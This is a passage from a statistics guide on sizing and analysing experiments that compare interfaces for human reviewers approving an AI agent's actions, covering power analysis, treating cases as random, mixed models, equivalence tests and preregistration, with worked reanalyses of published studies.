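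| Cases per reviewer | Reviewers per group to detect 10 points | Reviewer time, both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 27.9 hours |
| 12 | 39 | 21.6 hours |
| 24 | 28 | 21.7 hours |
| 48 | 22 | 26.7 hours |

Giving each reviewer 12 or 24 cases costs almost the same. If the company can find only 60 security specialists to hire, 24 cases each is better. If online workers are plentiful, 12 is safer because people tire and lose interest in longer sessions. Testing everyone on both screens would require fewer people than either option, but using the first screen could affect their results on the second.

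### Why more people can't make up for too few cases

So far the calculation has treated reviewers as a sample and the cases as fixed. The company wants to know whether the summary will help with next year's actions too, which makes the 12 cases a sample as well. If both groups have n people and judge the same k cases, the variance of the difference between them has three parts:

```
2σ²(person)/n + 2σ²(interface-by-case)/k + 2σ²(residual)/(nk)
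```

The person part comes from differences between reviewers, and the residual part comes from chance in single judgements. The interface-by-case part arises because the summary helps more with some cases than with others. This last part is zero in the figures above, as it would be if the summary helped equally with every case.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, give equivalent formulas for 15 designs. (They code the two conditions as +1 and −1, which makes their interface-by-case variance half as large and doubles the number in front of it.)

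The interface-by-case part of the variance is divided by the number of cases but not by the number of reviewers, so adding reviewers does not reduce it.

The data published by He and colleagues suggest how much an interface's effect might vary from claim to claim. One group checked claims step by step, while the control group judged each claim as a whole. The step-by-step group was 30 points less accurate on one claim and 16 points more accurate on another. After subtracting the variation that chance would produce in groups of this size, the interface's effect still had a standard deviation of about 10 points across the ten claims.

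If the benefit of the company's summary varied as much, 2σ²(interface-by-case) would be 10² = 100:

```
Variance that gives 80% power for 10 points:   (10/2.80)² = 12.7
Part due to the choice of 12 cases:            100/12 = 8.3
Left for people and luck:                      12.7 − 8.3 = 4.4
Reviewers needed:                              2 × 248/4.4 = 113 per group
```

The company would need almost three times as many people as the simple formula suggested. The benefit could vary even more from case to case. In the earlier example, the summary raised detection by 30 points on two faulty actions and did nothing for the other four, so the benefit had a standard deviation of about 15 points. With that much variation, the choice of 12 cases would contribute 225/12 = 18.8 to the variance, more than the 12.7 available. Power would then stay below about 64% however many reviewers the company recruited.

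Judd and colleagues find that many researchers assume enough participants will always give adequate power. They cite a review of studies in which participants judged whether people were lying. On average, the studies had 80 participants but only 12 people to judge. When one sample is much smaller than the other, adding to the smaller one usually increases power more. A study with 300 participants and ten cases would gain far more power from ten more cases than from ten more participants.

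The study can use more cases without giving each reviewer more work. Judd and colleagues show that, with the same number of answers per person, giving every participant different items yields more power than giving everyone the same ones. The company can draw 12 cases at random from the pool of 60 described earlier for each pair of reviewers, with one reviewer on each screen. The choice of cases then adds about 100/60 = 1.7 to the variance instead of 8.3, and each group needs about 46 reviewers instead of 113. If preparing 60 cases is too much work, the company could use three fixed sets of 12, each judged by equal numbers of people on both screens, with about 50 reviewers per group.

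The two groups must still get the same cases. If each screen had its own 12 cases, differences in difficulty would no longer cancel out, and the variance would grow by 2σ²(case)/k. In the study by He and colleagues, average accuracy ranged from 17% on the hardest claim to 96% on the easiest, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With that spread, separate sets of 12 cases would add 2 × 28²/12 = 131 to the variance. Even with unlimited reviewers, a comparison could not then reliably detect a difference smaller than about 32 points.

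Ignoring variation between cases also produces false positives. Suppose the screens are equally good on average over all possible cases, but the summary's effect varies from case to case by 10 points. The company gives everyone the same 12 cases and compares the reviewers' average scores with a standard significance test. With 39 people per group, it would get a significant result about 13% of the time instead of 5%. With 200 per group, the figure would rise to about 35%, because adding reviewers makes it easier to detect a difference that exists only because those 12 cases happened to favour one screen.

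Coleman raised this problem in 1964 and Herbert Clark later made it widely known, according to the blog post *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Clark's 1973 paper concerned language experiments, in which researchers tested a few words and drew conclusions about words in general. Forster and Dickinson ran computer simulations of such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that, in extreme cases, the usual tests could produce false positives at least ten times as often as intended.

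According to the blog post, researchers don't always need to worry about this. If the company's rules forbid exactly 12 kinds of action and the experiment includes a standard example of each, researchers can reasonably treat the cases as the whole population of interest and use the figure of 39. For most approval screens, though, the cases are a sample, since an invoice file, for example, is only one of countless ways to leak data.

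### What extra screens and subgroups cost

Adding two more screens makes the study more than twice as large. Four groups can be compared in six pairs, and testing each pair at the usual 5% level gives roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one false positive when all four screens are equally good. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Each pair then has to reach 0.05/6 = 0.0083, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.64 standard errors:

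```
n = 2 × (2.64 + 0.84)² × 248/10² = about 60 per group
```

Testing four screens with 60 people each takes 240 people, compared with 78 for a single comparison of two screens. With 20 people per screen, as in Hossain and colleagues' study, the company could reliably detect only differences of about 17 points or more between any two of the four screens.

The company will need fewer participants if it decides beforehand which comparisons matter. If it only wants to know whether each of three new screens works better than the log, it has three comparisons, and about 52 people per group are enough. It could also choose one main comparison, test it at the usual significance level and treat the rest as exploratory.

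Asking whether the summary helps some people more than others is more expensive still. Suppose it raises accuracy by 15 points for people under 40 and by 5 points for older people. The average effect is 10 points, and so is the gap between the two effects, which statisticians call an interaction. With half the reviewers in each age group:

```
Effect among everyone (n per screen):           variance 2σ²/n
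Effect among the younger (n/2 per screen):      variance 4σ²/n
Effect among the older (n/2 per screen):        variance 4σ²/n
Gap between the two effects:                    variance 8σ²/n
```

The estimated gap has four times the variance of the estimated overall effect, so the company needs four times as many people, or 156 per screen, to detect a gap as large as the overall effect. A gap half that size would require 16 times as many people as the overall effect, or more than 600 per screen. Uneven subgroups also increase the number needed. If only a fifth of reviewers were over 40, detecting the 10-point gap would take about 240 people per screen.

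With 39 people per screen, the company would learn very little about whether age changes the summary's benefit. It could more realistically recruit for the overall comparison and report each age group's result with a confidence interval, unless a difference between age groups would change the decision.

### How researchers usually choose the number

In *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman examined 220 user studies of AI explanations published between 2012 and 2022 and found that 88% did not justify their sample size. The studies that did tended to have larger samples. Justifying the number may lead researchers to recruit more people, or careful researchers may do both.

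Studies of this kind often appear at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. In *Small, Medium, Large?*, Ortloff, Martius and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to collect statistics from CHI papers published between 2019 and 2023, and found usable effect sizes in 599 of them. They divided the effects into thirds by size and call the median of the middle third, a correlation of r = 0.27, a medium effect. The median sample in studies with separate groups was 50 people.

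A study of median size, split into two groups, would have had 25 people in each. The textbook conversion turns a medium effect of r = 0.27 into d = 0.56, which such a study would have a 49% chance (power) of detecting. Ortloff and colleagues use a corrected conversion that gives d = 0.44, which lowers the power to 33%.

Even these odds may be too favourable, because significant results are more likely to be published, so published effects tend to be exaggerated, and because a study that divides 50 people among four groups has only about 12 in each. The median is also approximate. When the researchers checked 25 papers by hand, they found that GPT-4o had misread none of the effect sizes it extracted, but it had missed about a third of them and sometimes reported the full sample size for tests that used only part of the sample.

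Usual sample sizes also differ by research area within the conference. Papers on security and privacy, the area closest to the company's approval screens, had a median of 244 people in separate-group studies and a medium effect of r = 0.22. Splitting 244 people into two equal groups gives about 79% power to detect that effect with the corrected conversion and 94% with the textbook one.

Following custom can thus lead to very different numbers. Caine (2016), in *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI*, found that the most common sample size at the 2014 conference was 12. Many of those papers reported interviews or usability tests, for which 12 people may be plenty. But if the company split 12 reviewers between its two screens, it could not reliably detect a difference of less than about 25 points. Caine warns that a sample size isn't appropriate just because many others have used it.

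Caine also rightly objects to peer reviewers who reject papers because the sample feels "too small". A study's value rises gradually with each participant, and no particular number suddenly makes it valid. When money or the supply of experts limits the sample, Caine reports that the usual advice is to publish the number of participants required by the power analysis, the number used, and the reason for the gap. If the company can afford only 40 reviewers, it should write down before the study that this number can reliably detect a difference of 14 points, and then decide whether that is worth the money.

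### Default effects, similar studies and pilots

He and colleagues ran a power analysis using a default effect size of f = 0.25. Cohen's f is the standard deviation of the groups' true averages divided by the standard deviation within groups. They needed 230 people for four groups, 80% power and a significance level of 0.017, which allowed for testing several hypotheses. They recruited 284 to allow for exclusions and kept 233.

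The default is a poor guide to whether the difference would matter in practice. With the company's standard deviation of 15.7 points, f = 0.25 would mean a gap between the best and worst screens of about 8 points if two were equally good and two equally bad, or about 11 points if one were best, one worst and two halfway between.

The default turned out to be close to the observed effect. Average accuracy in the four groups ranged from 62% to 71%, which corresponds to an f of about 0.26. But 230 people gave 80% power to detect a difference somewhere among the four groups. To detect a difference between any one pair with the same power and significance level, with about 58 people in each group, the difference would have had to be about 7 points. A team that cares about one particular pair should base its sample size on that pair.

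Default values of Cohen's d also represent different gains in accuracy depending on the length of the test. A "medium" effect of 0.5 is 10 points of accuracy when each reviewer judges six cases, 8 points with 12 cases and 6.6 points with 24. Chance affects reviewers' scores less in longer tests, so the scores vary less and the same gain in points produces a larger d, even though the interface is no more useful. The company should therefore start from a difference in points and convert it to d only if its software requires that.

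Results from similar studies are a better guide than defaults, although no earlier study is exactly the same. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine that a bank employee's team had made a harmful mistake, and to judge how responsible the employee was. The employee's teammate was either an AI or another person. Nobody had measured this effect before, so the researchers based their expected effect size, d = 0.35, on related experiments about how people respond to algorithms. That required 130 people per group, which they raised to 150 to allow for technical problems.

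Their first experiment found d = 0.24, which was smaller than they had planned for and barely large enough to be significant with about 150 people per group. Later experiments found effects between 0.40 and 0.71. The first measured responsibility with one question and the later ones averaged three, which reduces noise just as adding cases does. The scenarios also changed, so the number of questions may not explain the whole increase. An effect size taken from another study depends on how that study measured the outcome.

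A pilot, a small trial run before the main study, is far too small to show how much better one screen is. Suppose the summary's true advantage is 10 points and the company tries each screen on ten people. The standard error of the difference is 7 points, so the pilot could easily show a gain of 3 points or 17.

If the company based its plan on the 17-point estimate, it would recruit 14 people per group and have only about a 37% chance of detecting the true gain. If it used the 3-point estimate instead, it would conclude that it needed more than 430 people per group and probably give up.

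Pilots are more useful for estimating how much scores vary, though the estimate is still rough. If 20 people had a standard deviation of 15.7 points within their groups, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 23. Detecting a 10-point difference would then take between 23 and 86 people per group, so the company should plan for a standard deviation above the one it observed. Pilots are best at revealing that a case is impossible, the instructions are confusing or a session takes twice as long as expected.

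Readers can seldom tell what a pilot contributed to a study. Ticona, Liaqat and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *What Do We Mean by “Pilot Study”*, used a language model to classify 904 CHI papers that mentioned pilot studies. Only 22.3% gave detailed findings from the pilot, and 6.1% gave none. These percentages are rough, because the model's accuracy in identifying where papers described their pilots was only 53% to 73% in hand-checked groups. If the company bases its sample size on a pilot, it should publish the standard deviation, the number of people and the calculation.

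### Estimating power by simulation

The formulas above are hard to use when reviewers differ, cases differ, some people drop out and the main measure is d′. Judd and colleagues provide a web calculator for designs that sample both people and cases, and a simulation can handle the complications that the calculator doesn't cover. The company generates datasets with a known true difference, analyses each one as it would real data, and counts how often it finds that difference.

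1. Write down the assumed truth. For the company, this might be 70% accuracy with the log and 80% with the summary, a standard deviation of 10 points between reviewers, 28 points between cases in difficulty, and 10 points between cases in the summary's benefit.
2. Convert these to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so that a skilled reviewer with an easy case can't end up with a probability above 100%. On this scale, 70% is 0.85 and 80% is 1.39. Check that the simulated averages and spreads match the intended ones, because the conversion shifts them slightly.
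3. Create the cases, giving each a random difficulty and a random benefit from the summary. Then create the reviewers, give each a random level of skill, and assign them to screens and cases by the method planned for the real study.
4. For every reviewer and case, add up the skill, the difficulty and, on the summary screen, the benefit. Convert the total back to a probability and let the computer draw a right or wrong answer.
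5. Remove or alter data as real life would. For example, let 10% of reviewers quit and another 5% click at random.
6. Analyse the result with exactly the code intended for the real data, including any correction for perfect scores or several comparisons. Record whether the difference is significant and how wide its confidence interval is.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 at least 1,000 times, with new reviewers and new cases each time. The share of significant results is the power. With 1,000 repetitions, an estimate of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points.
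8. Set the summary's average benefit to zero, keep its variation between cases, and run everything again. About 5% of results should be significant. A much higher share means that the analysis is ignoring the cases or has some other fault, and more reviewers will not repair it.
9. Change the number of reviewers and the number of cases separately, and try less favourable assumptions, such as a benefit that varies by 15 points. Choose a combination that still has acceptable power under assumptions the company would not be surprised to find true.

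## Analysing a small experiment without overstating it

When its 40 reviewers have finished, the company has 480 decisions, 12 from each person. Analysing them as if they came from 480 different people makes the result look more certain than it is.

### Twelve decisions by one person

A careful reviewer tends to be careful on every case, so a reviewer's first few decisions partly predict the rest. Later decisions therefore add less information than decisions by new people would. With the company's planning figures, 12 decisions by one person carry about as much information as 7.6 decisions by different people (1,875/248).

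In the first example, the log group rejected 78 of 120 faulty actions and the summary group rejected 90 of 120. A test that treats these as 240 independent decisions gives a standard error of 5.9 percentage points and a p-value of 0.09. Basing the standard error on how much the reviewers differed gives 7.9 points and a p-value of 0.21. If the screens were equally good, the first test would give a significant result about 14% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

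The simplest remedy is to calculate one score per reviewer, such as their detection rate, and compare the two sets of 20 scores. Welch's t-test divides the difference between the averages by a standard error that uses each group's own standard deviation:

```
t = (average A − average B) / √(SD_A²/n_A + SD_B²/n_B)
```

Student's t-test assumes that both groups have the same variance. An interface that helps some people and confuses others can easily violate that assumption, so Welch's t-test is the safer default.

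This analysis is hard to get wrong, and anyone can check it from each group's average, standard deviation and size. But it doesn't account for the cases being a sample too. Wolsiefer, writing about tests of implicit attitudes, explains that such a result applies to other people only if they see exactly the same items.

### A model with people and cases

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, recommend a mixed model, which can treat both the participants and the items as samples. They reanalysed several well-known datasets and showed that ignoring either source of variation can seriously bias the result. For the company, the model would be:

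```
Log-odds that a reviewer judges a case correctly =
    overall level
  + effect of the summary                      (summary group only)
  + this reviewer's skill
  + this case's easiness
  + this case's extra benefit from the summary (summary group only)

In R, with the lme4 package:
  correct ~ screen + (1 | reviewer) + (screen | case)
```

The data file has one row per decision. The model assumes that reviewers' skills follow a bell curve and estimates how wide the curve is, rather than estimating each reviewer's skill as a separate fixed number. It does the same for the cases. The interval for the summary's effect therefore accounts for the variation expected with new reviewers and new cases.

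The last term is important because the summary may help more in some cases than in others. As in the variance formula for planning the study, these differences do not cancel out even when both groups judge the same cases, so a model without the term would understate the uncertainty. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2011) warn that the common practice of giving each person and item only their own overall level can lead to "catastrophically inflated" rates of false positives. The warning applies whenever a person or item appears in more than one condition. Here each case appears on both screens, but each reviewer uses only one, so the company needs the extra term for cases and cannot estimate one for reviewers.

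Judd and colleagues also point out that some researchers set up the model as if each participant saw different items, even though everyone saw the same ones. This amounts to ignoring the items again. To avoid this mistake, the company should give each case one identifier that is the same for all reviewers.

A mixed model also handles incomplete data better. If one reviewer finishes 12 cases and another only four, the model gives less weight to the second reviewer's score, while the t-test counts both equally.

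### Too few people or cases for the model

A mixed model has to estimate how much the summary's benefit varies between cases, which is hard to do precisely with only a handful of cases. Even if the company could measure the benefit for each case exactly, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate from six cases. With 12 cases, the range is 0.7 to 1.7 times.

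Sometimes the software estimates a variance as exactly zero, which is one form of singular fit. This usually means that the data contain too little information to estimate the variance, and only rarely that the cases are all alike. The model then behaves as if the company had left the term out. In other cases, the software fails to settle on any answer.

Both problems occurred in an experiment in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 192 people four questions each from a pool of 192, so each question had only about four answers. Of the seven full models they fitted, two failed to converge and two had a singular fit.

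There is no exact number of faulty cases at which the model becomes reliable. With six, the company should use the t-test as its main analysis, state that the result applies only to those six, and show the detection rate for each case on each screen. With 30 or more, the model is a reasonable main analysis. In between, the company can run both and treat a large disagreement as a sign that the result depends on a few cases. It should also decide beforehand which terms to drop if the model fails. It should drop the term for variation in the summary's benefit last, because dropping it makes the result look better than it is.

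### Adjusting for experience

Researchers can also make the comparison more precise by adjusting for a covariate, such as experience. In the earlier example, the summary group had 13 experienced reviewers and the log group had seven. That imbalance alone accounted for a difference of 6 points, so an observed gain of 10 points becomes an adjusted gain of 4. In practice, a regression estimates the effects of the screen and of experience together.

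In a large enough study, adjusting for a covariate multiplies the variance of the estimated difference by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the covariate and the outcome. Experience explained 16% of the variance in detection rates in the earlier example, so adjusting for it would reduce the standard error from 7.9 to about 7.2 points. The six-case skill test would help less, because luck affects both the test and the main score, so they would correlate at only about 0.32. Adjusting for the test score would reduce the number of reviewers needed per group by 10%, or about four of the 39.

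These benefits depend on choosing the covariates in advance. With five candidates, such as age, gender, education, programming and experience with agents, there are 32 possible sets to adjust for, and each gives a slightly different answer. Simulations by Mutz and colleagues showed that someone who tries several sets and keeps the most convincing result will find significant differences too often. The company should name one or two covariates before the study and also report the unadjusted difference.

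Even well-planned adjustment can do more harm than good. For their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues planned to adjust for medical experience, legal experience, experience with constructed languages and fluency in English. None of these clearly predicted the results, and the analysis excluded nine of the 106 participants because they had not answered the questions. A company can avoid such exclusions by requiring an answer during screening, with "prefer not to say" as an option.

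### A null result that rules out a useful gain

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) describes the published form of that experiment, which tested whether an AI's advice about what to check helps people judge the same AI's answers. The experiment is a good example of how to learn something from a difference that is not significant.

The researchers recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom who had already completed a miniature version of the task. Over several weeks, each answered 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an artificial language. Participants first estimated how likely each option was to be correct. They then read an answer by GPT-4, knowing that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online before giving a final estimate. A randomly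 chosen half of the participants also saw six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

Before the experiment, the researchers simulated it and found that 106 people would give 90% power to detect a gain of about 8 points, or four more correct answers out of 48. They also specified their main analysis in advance, a Welch t-test on one score per person.

| | Correct with guidance | Correct without | p-value |
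|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (106 people) | 73% | 74% | 0.19 |
| First wave (67 people) | 72% | 74% | 0.027 |
| Second wave (39 people) | 75% | 74% | 0.54 |

The standard deviations were 6 points with guidance and 4 points without. With about 53 people per group, these rounded figures are enough to work out a confidence interval:

```
Standard error:   √(6²/53 + 4²/53) = 0.99 points
95% interval:     −1 ± 1.99 × 0.99 = −3 to +1 points
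```

Judging by the reported p-value, the unrounded difference was probably closer to 1.3 points, which would shift the interval slightly downward. Either way, the result rules out any gain of more than about half a question out of 48, including the 8-point gain the researchers were looking for.

That interval treats the 48 questions as fixed. Suppose the effect of the guidance varied between questions with a standard deviation of 10 points, as the effect of step-by-step checking did in He and colleagues' data. This would add 100/48 to the variance and widen the interval to about −4.5 to +2.5, which still excludes 8 points. With 48 questions, the conclusion doesn't depend on which ones the researchers chose.

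The interval is so narrow partly because most participants probably followed GPT-4 often, which kept their scores close together. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 75%. By comparison, the scores of ten other people who worked without any AI had a standard deviation of 12 points. The experiment shows convincingly that this guidance did not help these participants, but better guidance might have. Experts judged that only 39% of the research questions written for GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing their research, even when the answers were wrong.

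The ten people without AI averaged 73%, which Recchia and colleagues call comparable to the other groups. With so few people, the 95% interval runs from about 64% to 82%. The researchers also did not assign these ten people at random, and they rightly label the comparison exploratory.

### The wave that seemed to show harm

If the study had stopped after its first 67 participants, it would have reported that the guidance made people significantly worse. The researchers had planned two waves for practical reasons, but analysing them separately was exploratory.

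Recchia and colleagues also changed the conditions between the two waves. Everyone received $17.50 per question, but in the second wave participants could earn another $15 for each correct answer and no longer had to fill the remaining research time once they had reached a conclusion. Recchia and colleagues suggest that these changes may have hidden the harm by leading both groups to research more thoroughly, though they add that the second wave was also smaller.

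One should test whether the effect differed between the waves before trying to explain a difference. A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not show that the effects differ. Based on the rounded averages, the effect was −2 points in the first wave and +1 in the second. The standard error of this 3-point gap is about 2.2 points, so chance could well have produced it. The combined result is the better guide, and random assignment within each wave keeps the change in pay from biasing it.

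The planned mixed model estimated that people with guidance improved less between their first and final estimates (p = 0.010). The t-test on the same kind of improvement, using one average per person, gave p = 0.09. The estimated differences were almost the same (0.16 and 0.17 in log-odds), but the standard error was 0.060 in the model and about 0.094 in the t-test.

The structure of the model probably explains this. It included a separate overall level for each person but only one amount of improvement for each group, the omission Barr and colleagues warn about. If everyone in a group had improved by the same amount, chance alone would have given people's average improvements a standard deviation of about 0.3. The actual standard deviations were 0.46 and 0.51, so people did differ in how much they improved. The p-value of 0.09 is therefore more believable. Recchia and colleagues had made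 the t-test their primary analysis and gave it priority in their conclusions.

The model is still informative about the sources of variation. The standard deviation in log-odds was 0.85 across questions and only 0.29 across people. If a typical person assigns a 50% probability to the right answer on one question, they would assign 70% on a question one standard deviation easier. A person one standard deviation better would assign 57% on the original question. The model's fit was also singular for topics, which is unsurprising because there were only four.

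### Twelve people and a new interface

The final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also found little change in accuracy, but its result is much less conclusive. Twelve employees of a large technology company used both the existing display and a new one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each person judged four results with each interface, two of which were wrong. The researchers balanced the order of the interfaces and which tasks went with each.

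Participants judged 35 of 48 results correctly (73%) with the old interface and 37 of 48 (77%) with the new one. In the paper's breakdown by type of answer, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with either interface. The scores differed only because they rejected two correct results with the old interface and none with the new one.

| | Old interface | New interface | Hedges' g | Approximate 95% interval for g |
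|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.5 to 0.9 |
| Time for all judgements | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −2.0 to 1.3 |
| Time when they caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.5 to 0.1 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) when they missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.0 to 1.9 |

Converted back to percentage points, the interval for accuracy runs from about 12 points worse to 21 points better. The interval for the share of errors caught is wider. If all the judgements were independent, it would extend roughly 28 points in either direction around a difference of zero. A new display that helped reviewers catch an additional quarter of the errors would be a major success, and a study this size could easily fail to detect it.

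People who caught an error did so 41 seconds faster, but a standard calculation gives an interval from 91 seconds faster to 9 seconds slower, so this headline finding is not statistically significant. The increase in confidence is borderline, with a p-value of about 0.05.

These last two intervals are also too narrow, or at least hard to trust, because they treat judgements as independent. The speed result compares 13 judgements with 13 others, and the confidence result compares 11 with 11. The same 12 people made all of these judgements, and some made more than one.

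Timing only the judgements that caught an error causes a separate problem. The interface can affect whether someone catches an error, so the two displays may have led different people to catch different errors. If the new display helped people catch quick, obvious errors but made them miss more of the slow ones, the average time per caught error would fall even if nobody worked faster on any given task. Excluding participants for their behaviour after assignment causes the same bias. Comparing the time for all judgements avoids it, and on that comparison the saving was only 12 seconds.

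Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge that their study had low power, and they published every interval, so readers can see how uncertain the results are. Making reviewers more confident when they miss errors would be a serious drawback in a review interface, so the effect is worth testing in a larger study. The 22 judgements here, from at most 12 people, are too few for the company to reject a design.

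### How small studies exaggerate

When a small study does reach statistical significance, it tends to overstate the effect. With 20 reviewers per screen, as in the company's plan, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 5 points, so only a difference of roughly 10 points or more can be significant. If the true gain is 3 points, every significant estimate will be at least three times too large.

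In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) propose calculating how bad this would be. They start with a plausible true effect D and the standard error s, and imagine repeating the study many times. Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point.

```
Chance of significance, right direction:  1 − Φ(1.96 − D/s)
Chance of significance, wrong direction:  Φ(−1.96 − D/s)
Power:                                    the sum of the two
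Wrong-sign rate:                          wrong direction / power
Exaggeration ratio:                       average size of significant estimates / D

For D = 3 and s = 5:
  right direction  1 − Φ(1.36) = 0.087
  wrong direction  Φ(−2.56)    = 0.005
  power            0.092
  wrong-sign rate  0.005/0.092 = 6%
```

For the exaggeration ratio, Gelman and Carlin have a computer simulate many estimates and average the significant ones. With 20 people per screen, the company would get these results:

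| True gain | Power | Wrong sign, if significant | Average significant estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5% | 28% | 12 points |
| 3 points | 9% | 6% | 12 points |
| 10 points | 52% | under 0.1% | 14 points |
| 14 points | 80% | under 0.1% | 16 points |

The last column hardly changes. A significant result from this study would show an estimated gain of 12 to 14 points whether the true gain is 1 point or 10, so readers could infer almost nothing about the true gain from the size of the estimate.

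Gelman and Carlin apply the method to a study that reported a 17-point difference in voting preferences between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle (p = 0.035). Political scientists know that few people change their vote during a campaign, so Gelman and Carlin considered even a 2-point difference at the high end of plausible. If the true difference was 2 points, the study had 6% power. A significant result would have had the wrong sign 24% of the time and, on average, exaggerated the size of the difference by a factor of 9.7.

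The method's results are only as reliable as the assumed true effect, which must come from outside the study. With the voting study's own estimate of 17 points as the assumed effect, its power would have appeared to be about 55% instead of 6%. Published effects from similar studies are often too large for the same reason, so it is best to try several values.

Lakens and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* (S for sign, M for magnitude) that these measures help neither to design studies nor to interpret them. They recommend reporting the smallest difference that could have been significant, or an estimate corrected for the selection of significant results. They would also test whether the effect exceeds some minimum worthwhile size instead of worrying about its sign. Lakens (2025) adds in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”* that researchers who understand low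 power and selection don't need the extra concepts. In a reply to that post, Gelman defends the calculations and says that nearly every study should begin with a design analysis, preferably using simulated data.

Both sides warn against taking significant estimates from small studies at face value. Lakens's preferred figure, the smallest difference that would have been significant, is easier to report because it requires no guess about the true effect. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, for example, it was about 0.8 standard deviations for speed. The table is more useful before a study, when the company can still decide that 20 people per screen are too few.

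### Showing that two screens are about equally good

The company might prefer the log because it is cheaper, and want evidence that it loses little by keeping it. That evidence would have to come from an equivalence test rather than from a non-significant difference, which a very small study would nearly always produce.

The company first sets a margin, the largest difference it would consider unimportant, such as 5 points in either direction. It then runs two one-sided tests, one for whether the summary is less than 5 points better and one for whether it is less than 5 points worse. If both are significant at the 5% level, it can conclude that the screens are equivalent within that margin. The same conclusion follows if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −5 and +5.

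In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, the 90% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from about −2.6 to +0.6 points, so people with and without guidance were equivalent within 5 points, and even within 3. For Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the interval is roughly −9 to +18 points, which does not show that their interfaces were equivalent even within 10. Both papers report no meaningful improvement in accuracy, but only the first has enough evidence to rule one out.

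Anyone could make these results look equivalent by choosing a wide enough margin afterwards, so the company must set the margin in advance and base it on the decision it has to make. If the summary pays for itself only when it raises accuracy by at least 10 points, the company needs only one of the two tests, the test of whether the gain is smaller than 10 points.

Showing equivalence within a narrow margin requires a large study. Using the planning figures from the previous section and assuming no true difference between the screens, the company would need about 43 people per group to have 80% power to show equivalence within 10 points, and about 170 per group to show it within 5 points.

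### Writing the plan down first

Most of the advice in this section depends on making decisions before seeing the data. Researchers can record those decisions in a preregistration, a dated description filed in a public repository before they collect any results. Readers can then tell which analyses the researchers planned and which they thought of later.

Recchia and colleagues preregistered their three hypotheses, how they would calculate each outcome, the main tests, the mixed model and the conditions under which they would simplify it. This is why they did not present the harm in the first wave as their main result. But a preregistered model can still be flawed, and their mixed model gave a standard error that was probably too small.

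The plan "we will compare accuracy between groups" is too vague because it leaves open whether accuracy includes the correct cases, who counts as a participant, and which test will determine the conclusion. Simonsohn (2024), in *A Hidden Confound in a Psych Methods Pre‑registrations Critique*, discusses a study in which coders rated 300 psychology preregistrations. The study concluded that many gave too little information, especially those based on one popular template. Simonsohn disputes the analysis, but a plan this vague is inadequate whichever side is right about the template.

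The company's plan could fit on a page:

- The main outcome is the detection rate on the six faulty cases, with one score per reviewer. The false alarm rate is the second outcome, and a rise of more than 5 points counts against the summary.
- The main test is a regression on screen and prior experience with agents. Everyone assigned to a screen who judged at least one faulty case is included, and the report also gives the unadjusted Welch test.
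- Recruitment stops at 99 people per screen, without anyone looking at the results earlier.
- Any comparison by age, job or type of case is exploratory.

Afterwards, the company should publish how many people it assigned and how many finished, both groups' averages and standard deviations, the difference in percentage points with its interval, the results for each case, and the exact formula of any model, including terms it had to drop. For the first example with 40 people, an honest summary would be:

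> Reviewers rejected 75% of faulty actions with the summary and 65% with the log, a difference of 10 points (95% interval −6 to 26, p = 0.21). The study had 80% power only for differences of about 22 points or more. It does not establish which screen is better, or that they are equally good.

A report on a small experiment should also publish the data, with one row per decision and nothing that identifies the reviewers. Open data let others correct small mistakes. Recchia and colleagues, for instance, print the same odds ratio, 0.85, for an effect of −0.16 in the whole sample and −0.26 in the first wave, but an effect of −0.26 corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.77. Their data and code are public, so anyone can check which number is wrong.

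### Should readers believe these experiments?

Jason Collins, who works on using AI to improve financial decisions, has read hundreds of experiments on how people work with AI and trusts few of them. In *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research* (2025), he compares the field to psychology before its replication crisis, in which a large project reproduced only 36% of published findings. He complains of weak theory, very little preregistration, small samples and analyses flexible enough to give researchers several chances of success. Fewer than 10% of the papers he read had openly available data. When he asked authors for theirs, about 20% sent it within a day, mostly people in economics, management and business schools, and most of the others never replied.

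Collins partly blames the conferences, because CHI and two others whose policies he quotes encourage authors to share materials but do not require it. He recommends a "default of disbelief", which means changing one's mind only slightly after an interesting result until independent, preregistered studies have repeated it.

Most of his complaints don't apply to Recchia and colleagues, who planned their sample by simulation, registered the analysis, released the data and reported a result that contradicted their expectations. The study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues fits his description better. They had 12 participants and calculated nine effect sizes for accuracy, time and confidence, using all judgements and several subsets. Two of the nine became the study's best-known findings, though at most one of the nine intervals excludes zero. But they disclose the study's low power and report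 all nine effect sizes, so a reader who looks beyond the abstract will not be misled.

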